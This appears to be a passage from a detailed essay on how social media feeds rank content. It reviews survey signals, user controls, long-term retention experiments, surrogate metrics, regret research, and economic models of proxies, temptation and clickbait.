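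A company can search for a harmless-sounding survey question to justify demoting content it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. If Facebook tried many questions and kept the one that best matched its existing measures, the match is not independent evidence that those measures were right.

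Survey answers may still be informative. In 2020, Facebook found that posts with very high reach, especially those in the top 1% or 2%, were less likely than average to be called good for the world and more likely to be called bad for it. Most respondents presumably didn't know why Facebook had chosen the question.

Some survey models at the workshop correlated with long-term use and others did not, depending partly on how the question was worded. A company that mainly wanted people to use its product more could therefore keep only the questions whose models showed that correlation. Outsiders could judge the choice better if companies published every question they had tried, along with the results.

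### Why surveys are harder to game than buttons

Surveys have a clear advantage over likes, reports and "Not interested" buttons because the platform decides whom to ask. A small fraction of users accounts for most engagement, and some people press buttons strategically. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study that found Twitter users reporting or dismissing tweets to benefit themselves or a cause. Some platforms respond by capping the influence of such signals or giving each user a trust score.

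In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a video's 100,000 viewers have organized to damage it. All of them press "Dislike", while only 0.1% of the other viewers do. The campaign supplies 1,000 of the 1,099 dislikes, or 91%. If the platform instead surveys 1,000 viewers at random and everyone answers, only about ten of the answers, or 1%, will come from the campaign.

Random sampling protects less well against campaigns when few people respond. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 people, ten of whom are campaigners. If all ten answer but only 2% of the other 990 do, the campaigners supply about a third of the answers. Weighting can correct for this only if the platform can tell that campaigners are unusually likely to answer. Random sampling also doesn't stop a creator from winning sincere high ratings for a worthless video.

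### User controls

People can also tell a platform what they want without a survey, by blocking an account, muting a word or asking to see less of something. Most platforms at the workshop said that no more than a few percent of users used any control apart from following accounts. One had increased use of the controls up to tenfold by methods such as prompting people or making the controls easier to find.

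Low use of a setting doesn't prove that people are content with their feeds. According to a 2021 Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. Most people seem to keep the default setting, so neither figure shows how many prefer the counts hidden.

Users rarely press negative controls such as "Show Less", but the presses can be useful. Cunningham and colleagues report that these controls often agree closely with survey answers and quality scores. But a press can be ambiguous. In Meta's example, someone who presses "Show Less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible might want fewer posts from the cousin or fewer posts about cars. Meta has also seen people like a post and then ask to see less of the same kind, perhaps because they have had enough of it.

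Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, investigated whether YouTube's controls work. It collected data from 22,722 volunteers on almost 568 million recommended videos, and surveyed 2,757 participants about whether they felt in control. Even the most effective button, which tells YouTube to stop recommending a channel, prevented fewer than half of the unwanted recommendations. The volunteers had joined a project about videos that people regret watching, so they may have been less happy with YouTube than most users. That could affect their survey answers, but it is less likely to explain why the buttons often failed.

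In an earlier analysis with Mozilla, the design organization Simply Secure criticized YouTube's controls for being reactive. Someone who wants to avoid dieting videos generally can't object until YouTube recommends one. If the button then makes little difference, they have less reason to press it again, which may partly explain why so few people use these controls.

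## Ranking for return visits and long-term use

People who find a feed disappointing can stop opening it, even if they never answer a survey or press a button. Platforms therefore track retention, which they measure in daily users, sessions or days active. A misleading thumbnail can win a click and a withheld ending can keep someone watching, but people can consider how their earlier visits turned out when they decide whether to open the app again. However, a disappointed user may take months to stop using the app, while platforms typically decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks.

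### Tests that reversed over time

Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed several quality penalties from the feeds of randomly chosen users. The penalties on clickbait and on pages crowded with ads made the most difference. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active overall than users whose feeds had kept the penalties.

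This fits Gruber's prediction that demoting clickbait would reduce engagement at first but help later. The experiment removed several penalties together, so it can't show how much of the later loss came from clickbait. It probably understates the damage, though, because nearly everyone else's feed kept the penalties and publishers still had the same reasons to avoid clickbait. If Facebook had dropped the penalties for all users, publishers would probably have posted more of it.

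YouTube saw a similar reversal when it lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or "tabloid-style". After three weeks, watch time had fallen by 0.5%. After three months, it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group. A team that judged the change by watch time after two weeks would probably have rejected it.

Suppose that removing a penalty makes each visit 1% longer but reduces the number of visits by a further 0.1% each week (these figures are invented). Total time is up 0.8% after two weeks, level after ten weeks and down 1.6% after six months. A short test would mostly measure the gain, even though visits start to fall immediately.

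Two striking cases don't show how often a long test reverses the result of a short one, and people are more likely to retell a reversal than a confirmation. But participants at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop generally believed that ranking by many kinds of quality score increases long-term retention, and most platforms give such scores substantial weight.

### How Google measured people learning to ignore ads

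The Facebook and YouTube results show that behavior changed over time, but not how it changed. Google's search advertising team designed experiments to measure this change. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) examines whether people who see worse ads learn to ignore them, and whether people who see better ads start to pay more attention.

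Running an ordinary A/B test for longer could not reliably isolate the slow change in users' habits. The immediate effect of showing more ads varies with the season and with other changes to the site, and these variations can be larger than the change in habits. Hohnhold and colleagues therefore added a period at the end in which both groups saw the same ads. Any difference that remained had to come from what people had learned during the preceding months.

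The drawback was that they had to wait until the end for a result, so they also picked a fresh set of users every day and gave them the new version for that day only. These users saw the same version that day as people who had been seeing it for weeks, so a difference in how often the two groups clicked reflected how long each group had been exposed to it.

In ten such experiments, people's willingness to click on ads moved gradually towards a new level. The curves had roughly this form:

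change after t days = L × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

L is the eventual change, and τ sets how quickly people learn. As an invented example, suppose τ is 60 days and a change to the page raises ad clicks by 5% immediately but eventually makes people 8% less willing to click.

| Length of test | Share of learning completed | Loss of willingness to click | Net change in ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 21% | −1.7% | +3.3% |
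| 90 days | 78% | −6.2% | −1.5% |
| Eventually | 100% | −8.0% | −3.4% |

If the curve has this shape, engineers can estimate the eventual loss from its early part. Hohnhold and colleagues also built models that predicted the long-term effect of a change from the quality of the ads it would show. Each data point was a study that typically lasted about three months, so they had very little data and favored simple models to reduce the risk of fitting noise.

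Google acted on the results in 2011 by changing its ad auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. Over two years, it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. The general lesson of *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015), the conference paper behind this account, is that a short-term effect does not always predict the long-term one.

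In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the ads that members saw in their feeds and found a much smaller effect in the long term than in the short term. A platform would also make mistakes if it assumed that every early gain would later turn into a loss.

### Predicting an outcome that comes too late

Most platforms can't wait months for every decision, and a ranking formula needs a score within a fraction of a second, so they look for a surrogate, a quantity they can measure early and use to predict the later outcome. Return visits are also hard to trace to particular posts. If someone scrolls past 200 posts on Monday and comes back on Thursday, the platform can't tell from the visit which post, if any, brought them back.

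Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several early measures into one prediction of long-term behavior, which they called a surrogate index. An analyst first fits a formula that predicts long-term behavior from early behavior, using data on people for whom both are known. The analyst then applies the formula to the treatment and control groups in a new experiment and compares their average predictions.

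In this invented example, a platform wants to know how a new ranking will affect the number of days people are active over the next six months. Past data give this formula, where A is active days in the first two weeks and D is the number of times someone presses "Not interested":

predicted days = 10 + 6A − 2D

| Group (invented figures) | A | D | Predicted days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ranking | 5.00 | 0.30 | 39.40 |
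| New ranking | 5.05 | 0.28 | 39.74 |

The estimated long-term effect is 0.34 extra days per person, and the platform has it after two weeks instead of six months.

The estimate is right only if the new ranking affects later use entirely through A and D. Suppose it also promotes teasing headlines, which gradually make people distrust the feed and reduce use in later months by 0.5 days. In the first two weeks, this distrust doesn't lead anyone to press "Not interested" or stop visiting, so the index still predicts a gain of 0.34 days when the true effect is a loss of 0.16. An index like this one would have been wrong in Facebook's test of removing quality penalties, because activity after a month moved in the opposite direction from the long-term effect.

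The formula also has to describe cause and effect. People who visit often in the first two weeks tend to be people who would visit often anyway, so some of the six extra days associated with each early visit aren't caused by that visit. Persuading an occasional user to make one more visit won't necessarily turn them into a regular.

Xu, Chung and colleagues at Google tried to reduce this problem by comparing similar users. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems* (2022), they grouped people who visited a large platform equally often and looked for behavior that predicted who would visit more over the following five months. They then used that behavior as a reward in a recommendation system trained by reinforcement learning, and reported that live experiments confirmed its value. Matching users by past visits removes the most obvious difference between them, but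 it can't remove all the others. Someone who has just taken up woodworking, for example, may watch more carefully and visit more often whatever the platform recommends.

Past experiments offer better evidence than data on past users, because random assignment makes the groups comparable. Nilesh Tripuraneni and colleagues developed a method that uses old A/B tests to choose a proxy. It compares each test's effect on early measures with its effect on the long-term outcome. These effects can match by chance, because a group that happens to contain more enthusiastic users will have higher early and long-term figures. The method therefore estimates how much of each effect is noise, then weights the early measures much as an investor balances risk and return across several shares.

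The best proxy in their method depends on the size of the new test. In a small test, steady measures work better, even if they follow the long-term outcome only loosely. In a large one, noise matters less, so a platform can use noisier measures that follow the outcome closely. Either way, the proxy is based on changes the platform has tried before, so it may fail on a new kind of change.

### Pinterest's rewards from later behavior

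Pinterest, where people save images called Pins, now ranks partly by what users do after opening a recommended Pin. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) first looked for behavior that precedes more regular use. They selected users who had been active on at most one day in each of two consecutive weeks, recorded what those users did the next day, and checked whether they were then active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. About 4% were. Given one user who became more active and one who didn't, a model based on that day's behavior correctly identified the one who did 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

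Whether clicks predicted more or less regular use depended on how the researchers counted them. When people clicked more than they had in the past, they tended to use the site more regularly later. When the researchers adjusted for the number of Pins each person saw, the relationship reversed. Suppose someone usually sees 100 Pins and clicks on 4, but one day sees 500 and clicks on 10. Their clicks have more than doubled, but their click rate has fallen from 4% to 2%, so they were probably browsing without finding much.

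Under both methods, saving Pins, following a trail from one Pin to related ones, and exploring several topics in depth predicted more regular use. Glancing at many topics predicted less regular use after the adjustment. Platforms similarly told Cunningham and colleagues that actions that take more effort or show more intent, such as bookmarking a post or writing a longer comment, tend to matter more for retention.

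Wang and colleagues turned these findings into a reward for each recommendation, which adds up the valuable actions that follow it in the same session:

reward = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Each r is the value of one of the user's subsequent actions, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the credit for later actions. Say a save is worth 1, enlarging a Pin is worth 0, and γ is 0.9. After opening one photo of a kitchen, a user immediately saves a related Pin and leaves, for a reward of 1. After opening another, the user enlarges one Pin, saves the next, enlarges two more and saves a fifth. The reward is 0.9 + 0.9⁴, or about 1.56, so the second kitchen photo gets more credit.

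The ranking model learns to predict these rewards, and Pinterest adds the predictions to its value model. Engineers choose the weights so that immediate engagement stays about the same while measures related to retention improve. Pinterest also tested a penalty for Pins that people open and leave almost immediately, and a reward for Pins that interest someone in a new subject. The home feed tests used 1.5% of traffic and lasted three to four weeks.

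| Change to the home feed | Successful sessions, regular users | Successful sessions, less regular users | Total time, regular users | Total time, less regular users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for later actions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for quick exits | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| Reward for new interests | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

The reward for later actions also raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%, which is more direct evidence of retention. "Successful sessions" is a loose measure because a session counts if the user does any of several things, including searching or enlarging a Pin. Counting total time as a success has the same weaknesses as watch time.

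Wang and colleagues argue that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to faster returns. The median time to return was about 2.2 hours shorter for people whose sessions lasted more than five minutes than for people with shorter sessions. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is observational. Keen users have longer sessions and come back sooner, so the gap doesn't show that prolonging a session would make someone return sooner.

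Pinterest's first penalty for quick exits applied to Pins that people closed within one second, and the home feed's average results improved. When Pinterest measured for longer, it found that engagement and retention were getting worse among less regular users, and that the home feed was taking activity away from other parts of the app. It then reduced the cutoff to half a second for less regular users, and in a month-long test the trends in daily and weekly users were positive for both groups. The researchers might have missed the problem even with a longer test if they had looked only at the average.

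Pinterest has also ranked by a kind of return more clearly connected with value. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict whether someone would save a Pin and later go back to it. Someone who reopens a ramen recipe several days after saving it probably has a use for it. People reopened about 9% of saved Pins within a week, which gives the model far more examples than a survey would. In a two-month test with 24 million users, the new ranking increased the number of active users by 0.1%.

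Jiang and colleagues found that people who returned to a saved Pin sooner were active on more days over the following month, but warned against assuming that the early return caused the later activity. Active people may simply come back sooner. The two-month test is better evidence because Pinterest assigned users to the new ranking. The measure still misses Pins that are useful only once, such as a napkin-folding guide that someone remembers after seeing it.

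### Meta's question about coming back

*Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes Meta's test of a survey question that asked users how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. Users answered on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The question appeared immediately after a video in a personalized feed, next to a thumbnail that users could play to remind themselves of what they had seen.

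Meta collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025. It asked about randomly chosen videos, including ones people had skipped, so the sample includes failed recommendations, which Kuaishou's questionnaire largely leaves out. The researchers weighted the answers for nonresponse. They first tested the wording on eight people in the United States, which is enough to catch obvious confusion but not to show that people in all 18 countries understood the question the same way.

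Under the same conditions, separate groups of users were asked either whether the video was worth their time (76,263 answers) or how well it matched their interests (58,872 answers). Answers about returning were related to both, but were closer to the answers about time for learning, motivation and do-it-yourself videos, and to the answers about interests for videos on celebrities, technology and fashion.

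The researchers then tested which question best predicted whether someone would come back the next day. A person counted as returning only if they watched more than a minimal number of videos, so that opening the app by accident wouldn't count. The comparison model used four weeks of each person's past behavior, their activity that day, their response to the video, and some background information. Adding an answer to one of the three questions gave these results.

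| Information in the model | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Matches your interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. The comparison isn't entirely even, because this question is about nearly the same thing the model has to predict. It also mentions both the platform and the video. Someone who opens the app every day might answer "very likely" after any tolerable video, while someone losing interest in the app might answer "unlikely" after a good one. Such answers would predict who comes back, but they wouldn't show which videos bring people back, and the feed has to rank videos.

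A further difficulty is that the 83% figure depends on people's actual answers, which Meta doesn't have for the vast majority of videos. To rank videos, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simpler model to predict the answer from engagement predictions, information about the video and other signals. They counted the top two answers as positive and the bottom two as negative, and left out the neutral ones because including them made the model worse. Its output, p, is the chance of a positive answer, and it changes a video's score as follows:

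- If p is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount.
- If p is between 0.38 and 0.76, the score stays the same.
- If p is below 0.38, the score falls by β × (0.38 − p), where β sets the size of the penalty.

If β is 0.5, a video with a p of 0.18 loses 0.10 points and a video with a p of 0.36 loses 0.01. Videos in the middle range keep their scores, which limits the harm from uncertain predictions. Meta set the upper cutoff so that about 80% of boosted videos would deserve the boost, and the lower cutoff so that about 60% of demoted videos would deserve the demotion. About 40% of demotions are therefore mistaken, although the videos closest to the cutoff lose very little.

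Meta tested the new ranking for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.030% (±0.026%), or about one extra session for every 3,300. Likes rose by 0.17% and skips fell by 0.19%. Complaints fell more, with reported content down 1.4% and "Not interested" presses down 2.6%. The test is therefore better evidence that the ranking removed videos people disliked than that it brought people back. A ranking based on one of the other two questions might have done the same, but the paper reports no live comparison.

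The paper's full title includes "Long-Term User Value", but the paper predicts whether users return the next day. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues described the question in a 2025 preprint as capturing "longer term user intentions". The 2026 version acknowledges that neither next-day predictions nor a 14-day test can establish effects on value over a longer period. This limitation matters in practice, since removing Facebook's quality penalties looked beneficial for at least a month.

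### Reasons for coming back

A platform that could predict retention perfectly would still not know why people return. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, note earlier findings that people may return because they are satisfied, but also out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no good alternative.

Their own results partly support retention as a measure. They surveyed thousands of people about "tolerance", which they define as continuing with something after realizing you don't want it, such as watching part of a disappointing video. Respondents said it wasted their time and reduced their trust and enthusiasm. When a large video platform stopped treating signs of tolerance as ordinary interest, next-day retention rose by up to 0.67%. So ranking by retention can penalize content that wastes people's time, provided they notice and have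 somewhere else to go.

A platform can also bring people back by sending them notifications, without improving the feed. Instagram used to select notifications by predicting who would click on them. Meta (2022) described a newer method that estimates how much difference a notification would make. Suppose one person has a 90% chance of opening the app today without a notification and a 95% chance with one, while another person's chance would rise from 20% to 40%. The first person may be more likely to click, but the notification raises the second person's chance of opening the app by four times as much. Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications this way, with no decline in engagement.

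Sending fewer notifications is good for people who would have visited anyway. But the method concentrates the remaining notifications on people who would otherwise have stayed away, and a return visit doesn't show whether they were glad of the reminder. Pinterest found that using its rewards for later behavior to rank notifications raised weekly users by about 0.11%, but that increase also leaves open whether people were glad to be notified.

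People can turn notifications off, but few may do so. Cunningham and colleagues summarize internal Meta documents from 2022 that Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit against the company. According to the documents, young users rarely change their settings, and users in surveys called trying to change notification settings "overwhelming." These are extracts that the state's lawyers chose to support their allegations, not court findings. If the documents are accurate, though, leaving notifications on is weak evidence that a young user wants them.

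### Habit, self-control and regret

Experiments in which people stop using a platform can test whether their return visits reflect its value to them. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, randomly assigned some people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those people spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. Their subjective well-being improved, and after the experiment they used Facebook much less than before.

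A retention measure would have counted the participants as well served before the experiment, since they kept coming back, and would have counted their lower use afterwards as a failure. The improvement in their well-being suggests that some of their earlier use did them little good. Facebook may still have been valuable to them, since knowing about the news has value and most of them did not give up Facebook for good. The experiment also removed all of Facebook, so it can't show what a better ranking would have done.

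In a 2022 paper on digital addiction, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song used an experiment to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. When they paid people to use social media less, use stayed lower after the payments ended, which is a sign of habit. When they let people limit their own future screen time, use fell substantially, which suggests that people had been using their phones more than they wanted to. The 31% estimate comes from fitting an economic model to these results, so it also depends on the model's assumptions.

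Some people also stay because everyone else does. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Students wanted to be paid to leave alone, but many would have paid to have other students leave with them. These students would have preferred that the platform did not exist, but they used it because being the only one absent was worse. Retention doesn't distinguish students who fear missing out from those who enjoy the videos, because both return just as reliably. A better ranking wouldn't solve this problem unless it changed how much people lose by being absent.

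In the Los Angeles trial, a lawyer raised YouTube's billion-hour target with Goodrow. The target shows what YouTube once counted as success, but not how many viewers felt unable to stop watching.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) proposes that outsiders survey users to check whether a platform is serving their long-term preferences. If meaningful numbers of users regret their time there or report losing self-control, it treats this as a sign that the design is failing them. It also argues that predictions of long-term value need to be based on preferences people have expressed, because behavior is too ambiguous.

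In an invented example, 60% of users return in the week after trying ranking A, and 30% of those who return regret the time they spend. With ranking B, 58% return, and 10% of those who return regret the time. Ranking A has higher retention, but only 42% of its users both return and have no regrets, compared with about 52% of B's. A platform that counted regret would choose B and accept slightly lower retention.

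Regret surveys have the same wording and nonresponse problems as surveys about single videos, and people may exaggerate regret about a habit they think they ought to dislike. The surveys also leave out people who have already quit, who may have had the most regrets. But they can distinguish between two people who open an app equally often when only one of them wishes they could stop.

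## When a better proxy removes an exploit and when it selects a subtler one

A regret survey can reveal downsides that return visits don't, but it is still a proxy, and a feed that ranks by any proxy favors the items that proxy overrates. How much value the feed still provides to users depends on the size of the proxy's errors and on how creators respond once they know what it rewards. A ranking system that plans ahead may also be able to raise its score by changing what users want.

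### How much value selection recovers

Suppose that value and the proxy for it are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and the average value of items rises in a straight line with their proxy score. Let r be the correlation between the two. If an item's proxy score is z standard deviations above average, its expected value, also in standard deviations above average, is:

expected value = r × z

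About one item in 740 scores three standard deviations or more above average. For an item that scores exactly three, the formula gives these results.

| Correlation r | Expected value at z = 3 | Chance that the item is worse than average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4% |

Raising a proxy's correlation with value from 0.2 to 0.5 makes the chosen item two and a half times as far above average in value. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual survey answers. The predictions may correlate even less with value, since the answers are themselves a proxy.

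The rest of the winning score is error. When r is 0.5, the proxy behaves like value plus an unrelated error with three times the variance. An item at z = 3 then scores 6 points above average, where one point is a standard deviation of value. On average, 1.5 of those points are value and 4.5 are error, so three-quarters of the item's lead comes from overrating, even if no creator has tried to exploit the proxy.

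Under these assumptions, choosing from a larger pool still helps, because expected value keeps rising with z. But a correlation measured across all items can be a poor guide to the items at the top. In the earlier example with four videos, minutes weighted by next-day judgement correlate at 0.70 with minutes weighted by immediate ratings and at 0.44 with unweighted minutes. Yet the better-correlated proxy replaces the padded video at the top with the cliffhanger, which is worse by next-day judgement.

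### When a few errors are enormous

The formula also assumes that very large errors are extremely rare. If they are only uncommon, as in a heavy-tailed distribution, strong selection can erase nearly all of the gain.

Suppose value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and large errors become only 16 times rarer each time they double. An item with a score of 10 might have a value of 5 and an error of 5, or an average value of 0 and an error of 10. The larger error is 16 times rarer, but an average value is about 270,000 times more common than a value of 5. So almost every item with a score of 10 has a roughly average value and a large error, and its expected value is only about 0.4. At a score of 20, the expected value falls to about 0.2. If errors followed the same bell curve as value, the expected values would be 5 and 10.

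Engagement metrics can plausibly overstate an item's value by an enormous amount. A quarrel can bring a dull post thousands of comments, and a video can keep playing for hours after the viewer falls asleep. But value may have heavy tails too, since a video that teaches someone to recognize a stroke could be worth more than a year of ordinary viewing. Selecting the highest-scoring items goes badly wrong only if the metric's errors have heavier tails than value does, and a platform can find that out only by measuring the value of those items.

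Capping a measure limits the damage from exploiting it. Facebook's cap on reading time stopped any one visit from counting for too much, and a five-star scale does the same for any one rating. But a good item and an outstanding one get the same score if both reach the cap.

### Two selves sharing one session

Even without measurement errors, engagement can rise while value falls, because people don't always do what they want to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models this problem and compares it to eating chips at a party. A host who sees an empty bowl may refill it, even though the guest hoped someone would take it away.

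In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of a session. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". If the item appeals, the user goes straight on to the next one. If it doesn't, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while it still wants more, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. With every item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and it knows how the impulsive self tends to behave.

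A session therefore has two parts. The part that the reflective self wants lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W. After that, the impulsive self keeps going for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the parts gives:

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, the user wants five items.

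| Moreishness p | Items watched | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.84 | 0 | 0 |

As a platform tests increasingly moreish content, it sees sessions grow from five items to nine, and then the user quits. The longest session the user will tolerate, ten items at p = 5/6, has zero value to them.

Better content can also lengthen sessions. If it raises q from 0.8 to 0.875 while p stays at 0, the user again watches eight items, but the session is now worth 8 instead of 2. The platform can't distinguish these two changes from session length alone, however much of that data it records.

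Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to maximize users' well-being, so the failure comes from how it interprets behavior, not from greed. They also treat the reflective self's wishes as the user's real ones. This second assumption is reasonable for someone who regrets scrolling until two in the morning, but less so for someone who feels guilty about harmless fun.

### Content for which engagement is a good guide

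In this model, the content that maximizes engagement can differ from the content that maximizes value only because it is more moreish or because it holds the reflective self's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one simple video would have been enough, which resembles the padding that watch time rewards.

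Engagement is therefore a good proxy for value when no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a limit on how much value users lose when a platform ranks by session length. If moreishness never exceeds 0.1, value per item stays within 0.05 of 2, and the best content would produce sessions of five items worth about 5 in total, the user loses at most about 0.7. Lectures on a platform without autoplay might meet these conditions, but a feed that mixes lectures with celebrity gossip probably wouldn't.

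Removing everything moreish would also be a mistake, because content that people can't resist is sometimes better. Suppose v rises with moreishness, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1. With W and q as before, net value climbs from 5 to about 6.5 at p = 0.55, then falls to zero at about p = 0.9. Higher engagement therefore indicates higher net value only until p reaches about 0.55.

A platform can look for signs of which stretch it is on. If people's satisfaction with a session rises with its length and then starts to fall, the content is probably valuable but also moreish. The platform can also test this by suggesting breaks, since people watching on impulse tend to leave when interrupted. It can also compare time per visitor with the number of visitors. When content becomes more moreish, people with better things to do leave first, while those who remain watch for longer. Return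 visits can therefore reveal a loss of value to users that can't be seen in session length, provided that people stay away when a visit isn't worth it.

### Recommending what people will choose

Even when people's choices are a poor guide to value, recommending whatever has the highest predicted value can fail, as Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain in *Recommendation and Temptation*. One of them ordered the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight.

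In their model, each item has an "enrichment" value, which is what the user really wants, and a separate "temptation" value. People choose the option, on or off the platform, with the highest weighted sum of the two. In this invented example, enrichment has a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6.

| Option (invented figures) | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
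| Documentary | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Scrolling in another app | 1 | 8 | 5.2 |
| Studying for an exam | 8 | 2 | 4.4 |

If the user's alternative is another app, recommending only the lecture sends them to that app, where they get an enrichment of 1, while recommending the documentary gives them 6. If the alternative is studying, which is worth 8, the documentary draws them away from it, and the platform would serve them better by recommending nothing tempting. The right recommendation therefore depends on what the user would otherwise do, and platforms mostly lack that information.

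Anwar and colleagues separate the two qualities by assuming that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate an item than when they choose one. This assumption is plausible, and it is also the basic case for surveys. But ratings in the model still partly reflect temptation, so a feed that ranks by ratings alone would keep some of the original bias. The method did better than its competitors in simulations and on MovieLens, a public set of film ratings, but neither test measured what live users chose afterward.

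### Creators who choose both quality and clickbait

In these models the supply of content is fixed, but in practice creators adapt to what a feed rewards. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models a game in which each creator chooses how much to invest in quality and in "gaming tricks", such as clickbait. Both raise engagement. Tricks do so with less effort, but they harm users, who benefit from quality. Users refuse any item that would leave them worse off than not watching, and creators compete to have the platform show their item.

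In a simple version of the model, an item's engagement is its quality plus its tricks, and its benefit to the user is 1 plus its quality minus its tricks. Users refuse an item with a quality of 0.5 once its tricks exceed 1.5. Improving the quality lets the creator add more tricks before users refuse the item, so the two rise together.

Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in the Twitter survey data that Milli and colleagues had collected, using likes to represent quality and the tweet author's apparent anger to represent tricks. Likes and anger had a weak positive correlation, at 0.13 in the engagement-ranked timeline and 0.09 in the chronological one. This evidence is doubtful because people may like a tweet for its anger.

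We can also use the simple version to compare rankings. Suppose there are two creators, all users are alike, each unit of quality costs a creator 1, and being shown is worth 1 to a creator.

| How the platform ranks (calculated from the model) | Average quality shown | Average benefit to users |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 1.00 |
| By engagement, when tricks are free | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, when tricks cost half as much as quality | 0.14 | 0.08 |
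| By quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendations, because competing creators add tricks until watching is barely worthwhile. Random recommendations give creators no reason to make an effort or use tricks. The result depends on users getting some value from content made without effort, and it doesn't always hold when users differ in how much clickbait they tolerate.

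Immorlica and colleagues conclude from cases like the middle two rows that average quality falls when tricks become harder, because creators have less left to put into quality. They suggest that publishing the ranking formula, which makes it easier to game, might therefore improve quality. But in this example, the benefit to users rises from 0 to 0.08 when tricks become harder, because some creators use fewer tricks than the most users will tolerate. Average quality is therefore the wrong test of whether making clickbait harder helps users.

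Ranking by quality does best here, and when users vary enough in their tolerance for tricks, it can produce more total engagement than ranking by engagement. Under engagement ranking, each creator targets one group of users with as much clickbait as that group will accept. No creator can expect to win many users that way, so none invests much in content. A short A/B test would miss this benefit because it depends on creators changing what they make.

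Platforms can't observe quality, so they can only adopt a proxy that gives less credit for tricks, and in the model a partial improvement may achieve nothing. Suppose a unit of quality earns 1 point, a unit of tricks costs half as much, and the new proxy cuts the credit for tricks from 1 point to 0.6. Tricks still earn 1.2 points per unit of cost, compared with 1 for quality, so creators go on making exactly the same content. If the credit falls below 0.5, quality earns more per unit of cost and creators drop the tricks. The new proxy therefore changes what creators make only if it makes quality the cheaper way to raise a score, which a platform can't tell from how accurately the proxy rates existing videos.

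In the model, users know exactly how good each item is before they watch it. Real viewers often find out only afterward, which gives deceptive content more opportunity to attract them than it has in the model.

### Inferring value from return visits

Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a platform can't separate impulse from value using behavior within a session. In the Meta paper *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) try to separate them by when people return. (System 2 is their name for the reflective self.) They reason that a session driven by impulse may bring someone back within hours, while a useful one keeps bringing them back for much longer.

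In their model, each visit temporarily raises the rate at which the user returns. The extra rate at time t after a visit is:

a₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

The first part is the impulsive pull and the second is the pull from value. Each a is the average number of extra visits that its pull eventually causes, and each β sets how quickly that pull fades. In the main simulations, β₁ is 4 and β₂ is 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive pull has fallen to 2% of its starting strength, while the pull from value is still at 37%. The method compares many sessions with the return visits that followed to estimate which content appeals to each self. The platform can then rank by estimated value alone.

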